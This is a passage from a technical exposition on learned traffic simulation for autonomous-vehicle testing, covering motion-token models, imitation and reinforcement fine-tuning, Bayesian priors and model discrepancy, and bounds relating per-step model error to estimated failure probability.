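For *y* = 0.3, the average is 0.1, close to the middle, when most of the mixture is noise ($\alpha = 0.1$). When little noise is left ($\alpha = 0.9$), it is 0.99, so the path has settled on the right. Diffusion is slow, however, because the network has to run many times for one prediction, and a closed-loop simulator needs a new prediction at every step. Rahmani and colleagues regard this computation time as the main obstacle.

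### A traffic model built from motion tokens

Many of the strongest recent traffic models use a version of the bins, treating driving as a language with short movements in place of words. *Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023) was an early example. Several current models start from SMART, including the one in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025).

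The engineer first needs a vocabulary of movements, or tokens. Philion and colleagues build one from recorded movements between consecutive time steps. They pick a movement at random, discard all others within a small distance of it, and repeat until they have 384 tokens, each a change in position and heading. These reproduce the recordings with an average error of about one centimetre. SMART uses longer tokens of half a second, as does *UniMotion* (2026), which has 2,048 of them for road users and compresses a recording of 91 frames into 18 steps.

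Next, a program translates each recorded path into tokens. At every step it picks the token that brings the vehicle closest to its recorded position, and starts the next step from where that token ended. Each choice therefore accounts for the rounding error left by the previous one, so errors do not accumulate. SMART also cuts the road map into pieces of at most five metres and gives each piece a token.

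A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then encodes the scene. For each road user, it combines information from that user's earlier tokens, nearby pieces of road, and other road users within 50 metres. It combines them using attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the tokens. After several rounds of attention, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training uses the cloning loss with cross-entropy, summed over road users and time steps.

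To simulate, the computer draws a token at random from these probabilities. Trajeglish does this for one road user at a time. If $k_t^j$ is the token of road user *j* at step *t*, the joint probability for *n* road users is

$$p(k_t^1,\dots,k_t^n \mid \text{past, map}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p\big(k_t^j \mid \text{past, map},\, k_t^1,\dots,k_t^{j-1}\big).$$

The system under test can go first in this order and choose its own movement, and each simulated driver's probabilities then depend on that choice. Once every agent has a token, the program moves them all and begins the next step.

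Drawing agents' tokens one after another helps when the agents have to coordinate. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, and in the recordings exactly one of them goes, each half the time. If the model draws their tokens independently, both cars go in a quarter of the runs and may crash, and both wait in another quarter. If it conditions the second token on the first, neither happens. However, the order is arbitrary, and the model must draw the first agent's token without conditioning on what the others will do.

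SMART and its successors draw all the tokens within a step at once, which is faster. Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, do the same for cars already in the scene and draw tokens one at a time only when adding new cars. They justify this by arguing that road users are roughly independent given the recent past. Real drivers act independently in any one instant, and Philion and colleagues found that the dependence within a step is generally weak. But a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second, so with half-second tokens I expect the approximation to be worst in the close encounters that lead to collisions.

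The sampling rule can also remove behaviour that the network has learned. Some simulators sample only from the *K* most probable tokens. This keeps out absurd movements, but it also gives every other token a probability of zero, however often drivers made the corresponding movement in the recordings.

Lasting differences between drivers are harder to capture. If every driver takes a dangerous gap at 1% of junctions, the chance that a randomly chosen driver does so at two junctions in a row is one in 10,000. If a tenth of drivers take it at 10% of junctions and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but the chance rises to one in 1,000. A model can infer a driver's habits from earlier tokens, but the standard Waymo benchmark supplies only 1.1 seconds of history. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, instead give each driver four numbers, for safety,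 keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. They estimate these from the recordings, and a tester can then set them by hand. They expected safety to be harder to control than speed, because close calls are rare in the data. Control over safety became much stronger once they graded danger on a smooth scale instead of using a fixed threshold.

### What the recordings leave out

Most driving datasets come from sensors on a moving car, which miss whatever is too far away or behind another vehicle. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording car cannot detect. The recording contains the braking without its cause, and a model trained on it makes cars stop on empty roads. These stops inflate the number of rear-end collisions in simulation, and testers learn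 little from them about how the system under test copes when a car brakes for a reason.

A model can also miss a cause that is in the data because something else predicts the action more easily. Researchers call this causal confusion. The easiest predictor is usually the previous action. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute, for a few seconds each time. At ten frames a second, the action changes twice in 600 frames, so a model that always repeats the last action is right 99.7% of the time. In a simulation that starts with the car cruising, this model never brakes. Cross-entropy rules out that extreme, but a model that repeats the last action and occasionally changes it at random still scores well. It brakes about as often as a real driver, but regardless of the traffic.

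More recordings of the same kind don't help, since the previous action predicts the next one in all of them. Making each token cover a longer time step helps somewhat. With half-second steps, copying the previous action is right 98.3% of the time, which leaves more error that the model can reduce by using information about the road. Rahmani and colleagues describe a model, BehaviorGPT, that predicts several steps as one unit for this reason.

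Recordings also contain few recoveries. People mostly stay in their lane, so the data seldom show what a driver does half a metre from the kerb. A simulated driver gets there through its own small errors, and its next error is likely to be larger because the situation is unlike its training data. This mismatch is a form of distribution shift. The errors can grow with the length of the run, at a rate that theory can bound. Wu and colleagues create artificial recoveries by sometimes replacing the best token with a nearby one as they translate a recording into tokens, so that the next token has to lead back towards the recorded path.

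Behavioural cloning cannot produce realistic crashes because the training data contain too few of them. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which most of these models use, has about 487,000 training scenes of 9.1 seconds, or at most 1,230 hours. At 25 miles an hour, the recording car would cover about 31,000 miles. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, that distance would yield about a tenth of a crash, or roughly one if ten neighbouring cars are also counted. Even sharp turns are rare. Xiao and colleagues found that a few tokens, such as those for cruising and standing still, make up most of the data. Cloned drivers do crash in simulation, but largely because of the model's errors, and nothing in the training makes these crashes match human ones in frequency or form.

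### Asking the expert

Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, is the classic remedy for recordings that lack examples of recovering from mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents it as an interactive extension of behavioural cloning. The engineer trains a policy on the recordings, runs it, and collects the situations it gets into. An expert labels each one with the correct action. The engineer adds these labelled situations to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the process, so that the training data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce.

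This works well when the expert is a test pilot or a slower computer program. It also works when the agent is a machine, such as another aircraft's collision avoidance system, because engineers can run its software on any input. When the experts are members of the public, there is seldom anyone to ask. The recorded driver is anonymous and was never in the situation the simulation has reached. A hired annotator can answer instead, but will tend to say what a driver *should* do, while the tester wants to know what drivers do. That includes the 1% who stop halfway across the road, and estimating that 1% takes hundreds of answers for a single situation.

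*ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls frequent expert queries prohibitively expensive for traffic with many agents. People can more easily rank simulated runs by realism, but *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) cites a preliminary study in which one ranking could take more than 40 seconds. At that speed, one ranking for each Waymo training scene would take about 5,400 hours. A large company could afford this once, but the rankings go out of date whenever retraining changes the policy.

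### Learning from simulated runs

Adversarial imitation does without an expert. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell simulated behaviour from recorded behaviour, while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), has the objective

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,b)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[\log(1-D(s,b))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

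where $\pi_B$ here stands for the real drivers, $D(s,b)$ is the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the simulation, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety. If a pair is twice as common in simulation as in the recordings, the best discriminator gives it 2/3, and the policy lowers its loss by producing that pair less often. At a perfect match, *D* is 1/2 everywhere.

Plain cloning compares actions only in recorded situations. GAIL also compares how often each situation occurs, so it penalises a policy that drifts towards the kerb. Rahmani and colleagues report that the first application of GAIL to highway driving gave more realistic behaviour than cloning, especially in long runs. They also warn that training is unstable, especially with many agents, because each agent's learning changes the traffic for the rest. GAIL does not supply the crashes missing from the recordings,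 because a discriminator trained without recorded crashes will classify every crash as simulated, and the policy will learn to avoid them all.

Closed-loop fine-tuning starts from a model already trained by cloning. One method, CAT-K ("closest among top K"), runs the model in simulation and, at each step, chooses whichever of the *K* most probable tokens ends nearest the recorded path. It then trains the model on these choices. This gives the model practice in recovering from its own errors, using the recording in place of an expert.

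However, the recording shows only one of the things the driver might have done. If the recorded driver passed the post on the right and the simulated one has started to pass on the left, the token nearest the recording may lead back across the post. Ahmadi and colleagues object similarly to rewards based on distance from the recorded path, because abruptly returning to it in a dangerous moment may not be realistic. Chen and colleagues add that CAT-K trains on a single mode of behaviour per run, which makes it hard to preserve variety.

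Reinforcement fine-tuning trains the policy on a score for the whole run instead of on the recorded path. Pei and colleagues use the Waymo benchmark's realism score, which compares features such as speed and distance to other cars with the recording. Training makes the tokens in a run more probable if the run scores above 0.77 and less probable if it scores below. A penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, and another round of CAT-K training afterwards restores some of what the policy has lost. Ahmadi and colleagues score a group of runs together, then score the group again with each run left out in turn. A run gets a positive reward if the group's score without it is below average.

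These scores give little information about rare behaviour. The benchmark uses 32 runs per scene, and an action that occurs in one run in 10,000 has a 0.3% chance of appearing in at least one of them. Omitting that action therefore barely lowers a policy's score. A policy can also raise its score in unintended ways. Lu and colleagues warn that cars may seem to respond to a setting when they have merely stalled, and recommend checking physical plausibility alongside the score.

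Wang and colleagues correct the model's output during simulation without changing the trained model. They run the model many times, label the results using rules that classify collisions and traffic violations as abnormal, and train an evaluator to predict the labels. The evaluator gives each candidate token a score *R* between 0 and 1, and the simulator multiplies the token's probability by $e^{\beta R}$ before sampling. Collisions fell by 31% and traffic violations by 33%. This is an improvement if the eliminated collisions came from cars that stopped for no reason. But real drivers also collide and break traffic rules, and the evaluator penalises realistic human mistakes just as it penalises the model's errors.

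## Bayesian learning and uncertainty about the model

Maximum likelihood and behavioural cloning usually produce one set of parameters, which the simulator then treats as the truth. Bayesian learning keeps the whole posterior. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying the likelihood by a prior $p(\theta)$, which describes what the engineer believes before seeing the recordings *D*:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

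The denominator is the same for every $\theta$ and only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A simulation based on a posterior contains two kinds of uncertainty. The first is randomness in the world. Even a tester who knew $\theta$ exactly couldn't be sure whether the driver in front would brake in the next second. The second is ignorance about the model, because the tester doesn't know $\theta$. More recordings reduce this ignorance but not the randomness. For a single event, the two combine into one probability, but they affect the probability of repeated events differently.

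### The braking data again

Take the 2,000 seconds of recordings without a hard braking, and a uniform prior that makes every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally probable. The likelihood is $(1-\theta)^{2000}$, so the posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid D) = 2001\,(1-\theta)^{2000},$$

which statisticians call Beta(1, 2001). *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* gives the general rule: a Beta(α, β) prior becomes Beta(α + *m*, β + *n* − *m*) after *m* events in *n* trials. The numbers α and β therefore act like events and non-events from before the recording began, and engineers call them pseudocounts. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).

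To predict hard braking within *T* seconds, average over the posterior:

$$P(\text{braking within } T \mid D) = 1 - \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^T\,2001(1-\theta)^{2000}\,d\theta = \frac{T}{2001+T}.$$

For one minute this is 60/2061, or about 2.9%, where maximum likelihood gave zero.

The posterior also gives an upper bound on $\theta$. The probability that $\theta$ exceeds *u* is $(1-u)^{2001}$, which falls to 5% at *u* ≈ 0.0015. At that value, the chance of hard braking within a minute is 8.6%. Both figures match the classical results for the same data, but the Bayesian bound is a statement about $\theta$ given this recording and this prior, while the classical limit concerns how often recordings like this one would arise.

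Since $\ln(1-u) \approx -u$ for small *u*, both calculations give the same rule of thumb, that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or 3/*n*. This is the formula for the required driving distance, rearranged. The approximation is already reasonable at 20 trials, where it gives 15% compared with the exact classical limit of 13.9%.

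### How much the prior matters

Before any data arrive, a uniform prior implies a 98% chance that the driver brakes hard within a given minute, which is implausible even though the prior looks neutral. Uncertainty for Engineers' *Creating models in practice* remarks that the choice of a uniform prior is often somewhat arbitrary. Two other priors are at least as easy to defend. Reliability engineers often use Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. An engineer might use Beta(1, 9999) if an earlier survey found that similar drivers braked hard once in 10,000 seconds on average.

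| Prior | Predicted chance of hard braking in one minute | 95% upper bound on that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The last prior is equivalent to 10,000 seconds of driving, five times the real recording, so the answer depends mostly on whether the surveyed drivers are similar. The lecture *Bayesian Techniques for Parameter Estimation* warns that a poor informative prior distorts results for a long time. In its example, the prior for a coin's chance of heads is centred on 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the coin lands heads half the time, the posterior peaks at about 0.36 after ten tosses and still only at 0.46 after a hundred.

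*Decision Making Under Uncertainty* says that the prior matters less as data accumulate, and that the difference is negligible after thousands of coin flips. For rare failures, though, the prior's influence depends on the number of events, however many trials there were. With *m* events in *n* trials, the first two priors in the table give posterior means of $(m+1)/(n+2)$ and $(m+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$. These differ by half a percent after a hundred events. With no events, the first is about twice the second, whether the data cover two thousand seconds or two million.

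A prior that looks neutral for each part of a system can also fail to be neutral for the whole. Botts (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics*, describes a Monte Carlo method for modelling a system's reliability through its components when the only data are successes and failures of the complete system. Suppose an emergency brake works only if both its sensor and its actuator work, and it succeeds in 20 trials out of 20. A uniform prior on the reliability of the whole brake gives an expected failure probability of 1/22, or 4.5%. Separate uniform priors on the reliability of the sensor and the actuator give 8.9%.

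### Drawing parameters in a simulation

To use the posterior in a simulator, the tester draws one $\theta$ from it, simulates a whole rollout with that value, notes whether the rollout fails, and starts again with a new draw. The share of failures then estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{\text{fail}}(\theta) \mid D\big] = \int P_{\text{fail}}(\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

Reinforcement learning has a similar procedure, Thompson sampling, in which a controller draws one model from its current beliefs and plans as if that model were true.

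It is tempting to draw a new $\theta$ at every time step instead, since each draw comes from the right distribution. But this changes the answer. Consider the chance that the driver brakes hard in both of two given seconds. With one draw per rollout it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \frac{2}{2002 \times 2003},$$

or about one in two million. With a new draw each second it is $\mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 = 1/2002^2$, about one in four million. Redrawing halves the probability because one hard braking is evidence of a driver who brakes hard often, and the next draw discards that evidence. In fact, a simulator that redraws every second behaves exactly like one with $\theta$ fixed at the posterior mean of 1/2002, so all the sampling has achieved nothing.

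Redrawing can make the estimated probability too high or too low. For at least one hard braking in a minute, it gives 2.95% instead of the correct 2.91%, a negligible difference, but for at least one in an hour it gives 83% instead of 64%. The estimate is too low when an accident requires two hard brakings, as it might if the first uses up most of the gap. In general, a draw should last as long as the unknown quantity stays the same: a driver's habits for as long as that driver is in the scene, and road friction until the surface changes.

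### An average or a bound

Suppose the following car hits the one in front in a tenth of the runs with hard braking, so *c* = 0.1. The average failure probability for a one-minute run is then 0.29%, and its 95% upper credible bound is 0.86%. With one rollout per draw of $\theta$, the tester can estimate only the average. To estimate the bound, the tester needs to run many rollouts for each draw, estimate each draw's failure probability, and take the 95th percentile of these estimates. A thousand draws with 10,000 rollouts each would require ten million rollouts.

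The average is the right number for a single ride. For a fleet that meets this situation 100,000 times, the average implies about 290 collisions, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate corresponds to 860 or more. Over a large fleet, the randomness of individual encounters averages out but uncertainty about $\theta$ remains, because every car meets the same population of drivers. A regulator deciding on a release would therefore want the bound as well as the average.

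However, a bound alone can leave out an unlikely but serious fault. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a software fault makes the controller fail in half of its runs, and that otherwise it never fails. The average failure probability is then 1.5%, but the 95% upper bound is zero.

### Transition tables and Gaussian processes

For a table of transition probabilities, the usual prior on each row is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It has a pseudocount $\alpha_j$ for every next state *j*, and learning again consists of adding the recorded counts $m_j$:

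$$P(\text{next state } j \mid D) = \frac{\alpha_j + m_j}{\sum_k (\alpha_k + m_k)}.$$

A prior also gives probabilities for situations that are missing from the data. The textbook chapter *Parameter Learning* fits a small Bayesian network to four records, in which two of the four combinations of causes never occur. For those two combinations, the maximum likelihood estimate is zero divided by zero, and the program returns "not a number". With a pseudocount of 1 for each outcome, both outcomes get probability one half. The same method can estimate the conditional probability tables in Bayesian networks of aircraft behaviour.

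With many possible outcomes, though, pseudocounts of 1 are a strong assumption. If a row has 100 speed bins and all 50 recorded moves fall into the same bin, the other 99 bins get a combined probability of 66%. With pseudocounts of 0.01, they get 1.9%. Either way, the Dirichlet treats the bins as unrelated. Unless the recordings distinguish the two outcomes, the model therefore gives a car at 100 kilometres an hour the same probability of being stationary a second later as of having slowed by 1 kilometre an hour.

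A Gaussian process lets neighbouring situations share information. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, under which the values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The engineer chooses the covariance, often

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\lambda^2}\right),$$

so that inputs much closer together than the length scale $\lambda$ have nearly the same output. Let *y* be the recorded outputs, *K* the matrix of covariances between the recorded inputs, $k_*$ the vector of covariances between those inputs and a new input $x_*$, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction at $x_*$ has mean and variance

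$$\mu_* = k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad v_* = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_*.$$

In the earlier brake example, the best line predicted a loss of one metre per second for each unit of pressure. We can model the departure from that line as a Gaussian process with $\sigma_f = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, using only the trial at pressure 4 to keep the calculation short. The standard deviation of the departure is then 0.2 metres per second at pressure 4, 0.8 at pressure 6 and 1.0 at pressure 12. The error bars widen away from the data, as they should, but they stop widening at $\sigma_f$, which the engineer chose. If the tyres allow a loss of only nine metres per second, the prediction of 12 at pressure 12 is off by three standard deviations. Estimating $\sigma_f$ from the four small residuals would probably make things worse, because the estimate would be about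 0.2 or less.

In a rollout, the simulator must use one function from the Gaussian process for the whole run. Suppose a car brakes at pressure 6 for five seconds. With a single function, the same departure applies every second, and the error in the final speed has a standard deviation of 4.0 metres per second, compared with 1.8 if the simulator draws a new departure every second. To keep to one function, the simulator has to condition each value on those it has already drawn in that run. It also has to invert a matrix, which takes a thousand times the computation for ten times as many recordings.

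### Approximations for large models

Outside such cases, the integral in Bayes' rule has no closed-form solution. *Bayesian Techniques for Parameter Estimation* suggests ordinary numerical integration for up to about four parameters and sparse grids for up to about 40. Many engineering models have 10 to 50 parameters, and neural networks can have millions.

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the integral. In its simplest form, the computer starts at some $\theta$, proposes a nearby value $\theta'$, and moves there with probability

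$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')}{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}\right).$$

The unknown denominator cancels. With the braking data and a uniform prior, the computer always accepts a proposed move from 0.0015 to 0.0005 and accepts the reverse move 13.5% of the time. In the long run, the chain spends time at each value in proportion to its posterior probability. Early samples still depend on the starting point, so engineers discard them. Each proposal requires computing a new likelihood, which may mean running a slow simulation. A calibration study in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* therefore proposes correcting a fast, crude model with results from a slow, accurate one and sampling with the corrected model.

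Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The engineer picks a simple family of distributions $q_\phi(\theta)$, often independent Gaussians, and adjusts $\phi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}[\log p(D \mid \theta)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

This brings $q_\phi$ as close to the posterior as the family allows. It works for large networks, but $q_\phi$ is often too narrow. If the posterior is Gaussian and two parameters have a correlation of 0.95, the best pair of independent Gaussians has standard deviations 31% as large as the true posterior's.

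A still simpler method is to train an ensemble of perhaps five networks from different random starting weights, sometimes on resampled data, and use the differences between their predictions to measure uncertainty about the model. In simulation, each rollout uses one network from start to finish. The predictions often differ more where data are sparse, which makes ensembles useful for spotting unfamiliar situations. But five networks approximate the posterior very coarsely. Even if they were perfect posterior draws, all five would miss a possibility with a probability of 1% about 95% of the time. The problem is worse with the braking data, which contain 2,000 seconds without a hard braking. Every network trained to maximum likelihood on these data converges towards $\theta = 0$, and resampling doesn't help because all the resamples are identical. The networks therefore all give the same prediction,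 although the Bayesian bound on the probability of a hard braking within one minute is 8.6%.

### Calibration when conditions change

Error bars are calibrated if they contain the true value as often as they should, which is 95% of the time for 95% intervals. *Bayesian Techniques for Parameter Estimation* includes a test on a damped spring. In 10,000 simulated experiments, 9,455 confidence intervals contained the true damping, close to the intended 95%. This is the easiest case, because the simulated data came from the same equation that was fitted, with the same kind of noise.

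Distribution shift can ruin calibration without any warning in the original data. In the earlier braking example, the brakes work at full strength on dry roads and at a fifth of full strength on ice, and 1% of the recordings come from ice. If every trial uses pressure 2, a single Gaussian model of all the roads predicts a speed loss of 1.98 metres per second, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 2.5. If the noise on each surface has a standard deviation of 0.19, this interval contains about 98% of the recorded outcomes, so it looks slightly too wide. On ice the loss is about 0.4, and the interval contains almost none of the outcomes. The model would look just as well calibrated on held-out recordings from the same mix of roads. Checking each surface separately would expose the problem, provided that someone recorded the surface.

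### Confidence inside the wrong model class

The brake model points to the main objection to Bayesian learning as a safeguard, which is that a posterior only divides probability among the members of one family of models. Those probabilities add up to 1 even if every member is wrong. As data accumulate, the posterior normally concentrates on the same limit as maximum likelihood, so its width does not measure how well the best member fits.

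The braking example shows how far off this can be. The model assumes that every driver has the same $\theta$. Suppose instead that four in five drivers never brake hard, that the rest do so once every 100 seconds on average, and that all 2,000 seconds of data came from one driver who never does. A randomly chosen driver then has a 9.1% probability of braking hard within a given minute, which is already above the 95% bound of 8.6%. Recording the same driver for ten times as long would lower the bound to 0.9%, but the true probability would still be 9.1%. *Creating models in practice* points out more generally that the likelihood is also a form of prior knowledge and needs as much care as the prior.

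One response is to enlarge the model family. If the model gives each driver a separate $\theta$ drawn from an unknown population, a long recording of one driver narrows the posterior for that driver and leaves it wide for everyone else. This fixes only the faults that the engineer has identified, so the model also needs a more general allowance for error to cover the rest.

### The discrepancy term

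In 2001 Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed to include the model's error as an unknown in its own right. They objected to the usual practice of fitting a model and then predicting as if the fitted values were exact. Their framework keeps the uncertainty about the parameters and also tries to correct the error that remains at the best fit. In simplified form, for a model output $\eta(x,\theta)$,

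$$y_i = \eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement noise and $\delta$ is the discrepancy, a function with a Gaussian process prior. They illustrated the method with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning model discrepancy*, maintain that every simulator has some discrepancy, even when its parameters are the true ones.

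The data constrain only the sum of $\eta$ and $\delta$, so only the priors can separate them. For a brake model $b\,u + \delta(u)$, raising *b* by 0.1 and lowering $\delta(u)$ by $0.1u$ changes no prediction. In 2014 Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan worked through a similar example, a simple machine that *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) also describes as a straight line plus a discrepancy. They found that ignoring the discrepancy can lead to biased and overconfident estimates. Including it gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter only with realistic prior information about the discrepancy.

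For example, suppose a brake loses effect at high pressure, so that the true loss of speed is $u/(1+u/20)$ and the brake's strength at very low pressure is exactly 1. The engineer runs 1,000 trials at each of the pressures 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a noise of 0.2 metres per second. Without a discrepancy term, and with a flat prior, the posterior for *b* has a 95% interval from 0.856 to 0.861, which is very narrow and excludes the true value of 1. If the engineer adds $\delta$ with a prior mean of zero, the prior favours the wrong *b* because it favours small discrepancies. The discrepancy has to reach −0.67 at pressure 4 if *b* is 1, but its size never needs to exceed about 0.1 if *b* is 0.86. An engineer who knows that the loss of effect vanishes at low pressure can require $\delta$ and its slope to be zero at *u* = 0, which moves the estimate of *b* back towards 1.

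For braking at pressures from 1 to 4, the distinction makes little difference, because the sum is right either way. Emergency braking is outside that range. Far from the data, a discrepancy with a prior mean of zero returns to zero, so at pressure 12 the model with the wrong *b* predicts a loss of 10.3 metres per second, while the real brake achieves 7.5. The error bars there depend on the prior variance of $\delta$, which the engineer again must choose. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the guidance for a statistical software package, calls this assessment difficult and subtle, and describes the discrepancy as a useful device for which no true value exists.

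*Calibration and Sensitivity* describes history matching as a popular and more hands-on alternative. The engineer discards every $\theta$ whose predictions are further from the observations than noise and a stated allowance for discrepancy can explain, and keeps the rest without ranking them. If no value remains, either the model is inadequate or the allowance is too small. An ordinary posterior would still have spread its probability over those same values.

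## How small model errors become errors in failure probability

Likelihoods, posteriors and discrepancy terms describe how well a model predicts one step at a time. Each simulated run applies the model hundreds of times in a row, and the failure probability being estimated may be one in 100,000 or less. Several theorems connect one-step errors to errors over a whole run. Their results range from no growth in error to exponential growth with the length of the run, because they use different error measures and assumptions.

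### Adding up one-step errors

The total variation distance between two distributions *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac12\int |p-q|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If real drivers brake hard at a certain junction 3% of the time, simulated drivers do so 2% of the time, and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.01. A run failing is also an event, so the error in the failure probability is at most the total variation distance between the real and modelled distributions of rollouts.

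Nobody can measure that distance directly, but a sum over steps bounds it. Let $e(s,a)$ be the distance between the real and the modelled distribution of the next state, given state *s* and action *a*, and suppose that only the transition model contains errors. Then

$$\big|P_{\text{fail}}^{\text{real}} - P_{\text{fail}}^{\text{model}}\big| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[e(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

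We can prove this by imagining the real world and the simulator running side by side from the same starting state, with the same sensor errors and controller. While both are in the same state, their distributions for the next state overlap by $1-e$. We can therefore arrange the random draws so that both move to the same next state with probability $1-e$ and diverge with probability *e*, without changing the distribution of either run. The chance that they first diverge at step *t* is at most the expected value of *e* at that step of a real run, so the chance that they ever diverge is at most the sum of these expected values over all steps. If they never diverge, either both fail or neither does. Errors in the starting states and the sensor model add terms of the same kind.

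A one-step error of 0.001 would be excellent for a learned driver, but over 100 steps it allows an error of up to 0.1 in the failure probability. If the simulated failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the bound allows any real rate from zero to about 10%.

The bound can't be much tighter in general. In the braking example, suppose the real driver brakes hard once in 1,000 seconds on average, the simulated driver never does, and the controller fails whenever it happens. The one-step error is 0.001 per second. Over 100 seconds, the real failure probability is $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%, while the simulated probability is zero. For the sum of the one-step errors over those 100 seconds to stay below 1 in 100,000, they would have to average less than one in ten million. By the rule of three, just ruling out a missing behaviour of that frequency takes 30 million independent seconds without it, almost a year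 of continuous recording.

Most errors do less harm than this, because most single steps hardly affect whether the run fails. A tighter bound accounts for this. Let $V(s')$ be the modelled probability that a run fails from state $s'$ onwards. A fully modelled run can be turned into a real one by replacing the model with reality one step at a time, beginning with the first. Each replacement changes the failure probability by the difference between the average of $V$ under the real and modelled next-state distributions. That difference is at most $e(s,a)$ times the range of $V$ over the possible next states. If no single step can change the modelled failure probability by more than 0.0001, then 100 steps with an error of 0.001 each give a total error of at most 1 in 100,000. A tester can compute $V$ by simulation, but the range has to include every next state that can occur in reality, and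 the dangerous ones may be missing from the recordings.

Both bounds also average over real runs *with the system under test in the loop*. Recordings of people driving among people contain a different mix of situations, so they give a different average. If the new controller makes cars behind it brake ten times as often, errors in modelling a braking driver count ten times as much as in the recordings.

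### Why cloning errors can grow with the square of time

Ross and Bagnell published the classic analysis of behavioural cloning in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate its result in terms of reward, the score that an agent collects during a run. Let *R* be the largest possible total reward, and let $\bar e$ be the average probability, per step of the expert's own runs, that the clone chooses a different action from the expert. The clone then loses at most about

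$$R \cdot T \cdot \bar e.$$

If the maximum reward per step is 1, *R* equals *T* and the loss can grow as $T^2$. One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps over which a mistake can keep reducing reward. Ross and Bagnell proved that this quadratic growth can occur with as few as three states.

Suppose a real driver never leaves the lane, while the clone leaves it with probability 0.001 at each step. If the clone never returns, it spends an average of 4.9 of 100 steps outside the lane. If it always returns on the next step, the average is 0.1. The chance of leaving the lane at least once is about 9.5% in both cases.

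For a failure probability, the error bound grows linearly with *T*, as the sum of one-step errors does. If a run scores 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, then *R* = 1 and the quadratic bound becomes $T\bar e$. This holds for any pass-or-fail requirement, such as "no more than five seconds outside the lane". The bound is quadratic in *T* only when the tester wants the average of a quantity that accumulates over the run, such as the time spent outside the lane.

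Quadratic growth was the main argument for DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the clone's own mistakes. DAgger's bound replaces *R* with a recoverability constant $\mu$, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a failure probability, $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the chance of failure, which may be close to 1 at a junction and very small on an empty road.

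### When longer runs do no extra harm

Foster and colleagues obtained a bound that does not grow with *T*. They study cloning with log loss, which is maximum likelihood applied to the recorded actions, and measure error over whole runs with the squared Hellinger distance

$$H^2(P,Q) = \int \big(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big)^2.$$

Suppose the engineer chooses among a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies using *n* recorded runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between the real runs and those of the chosen policy satisfies

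$$H^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the expert is deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation, the loss of reward is at most $4R\,H^2$. Neither formula contains the length of the run.

The step-by-step sum counts a run with fifty wrong actions fifty times. The proof by Foster and colleagues counts it once, because it uses the probability that a run contains *any* wrong action. Longer recordings are more likely to expose mistakes spread thinly over many runs. They reveal little more when the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs, but then only those few runs go wrong. Ross and Bagnell's result remains true because it takes the one-step error as given, whereas the result by Foster and colleagues starts from the number of recorded runs.

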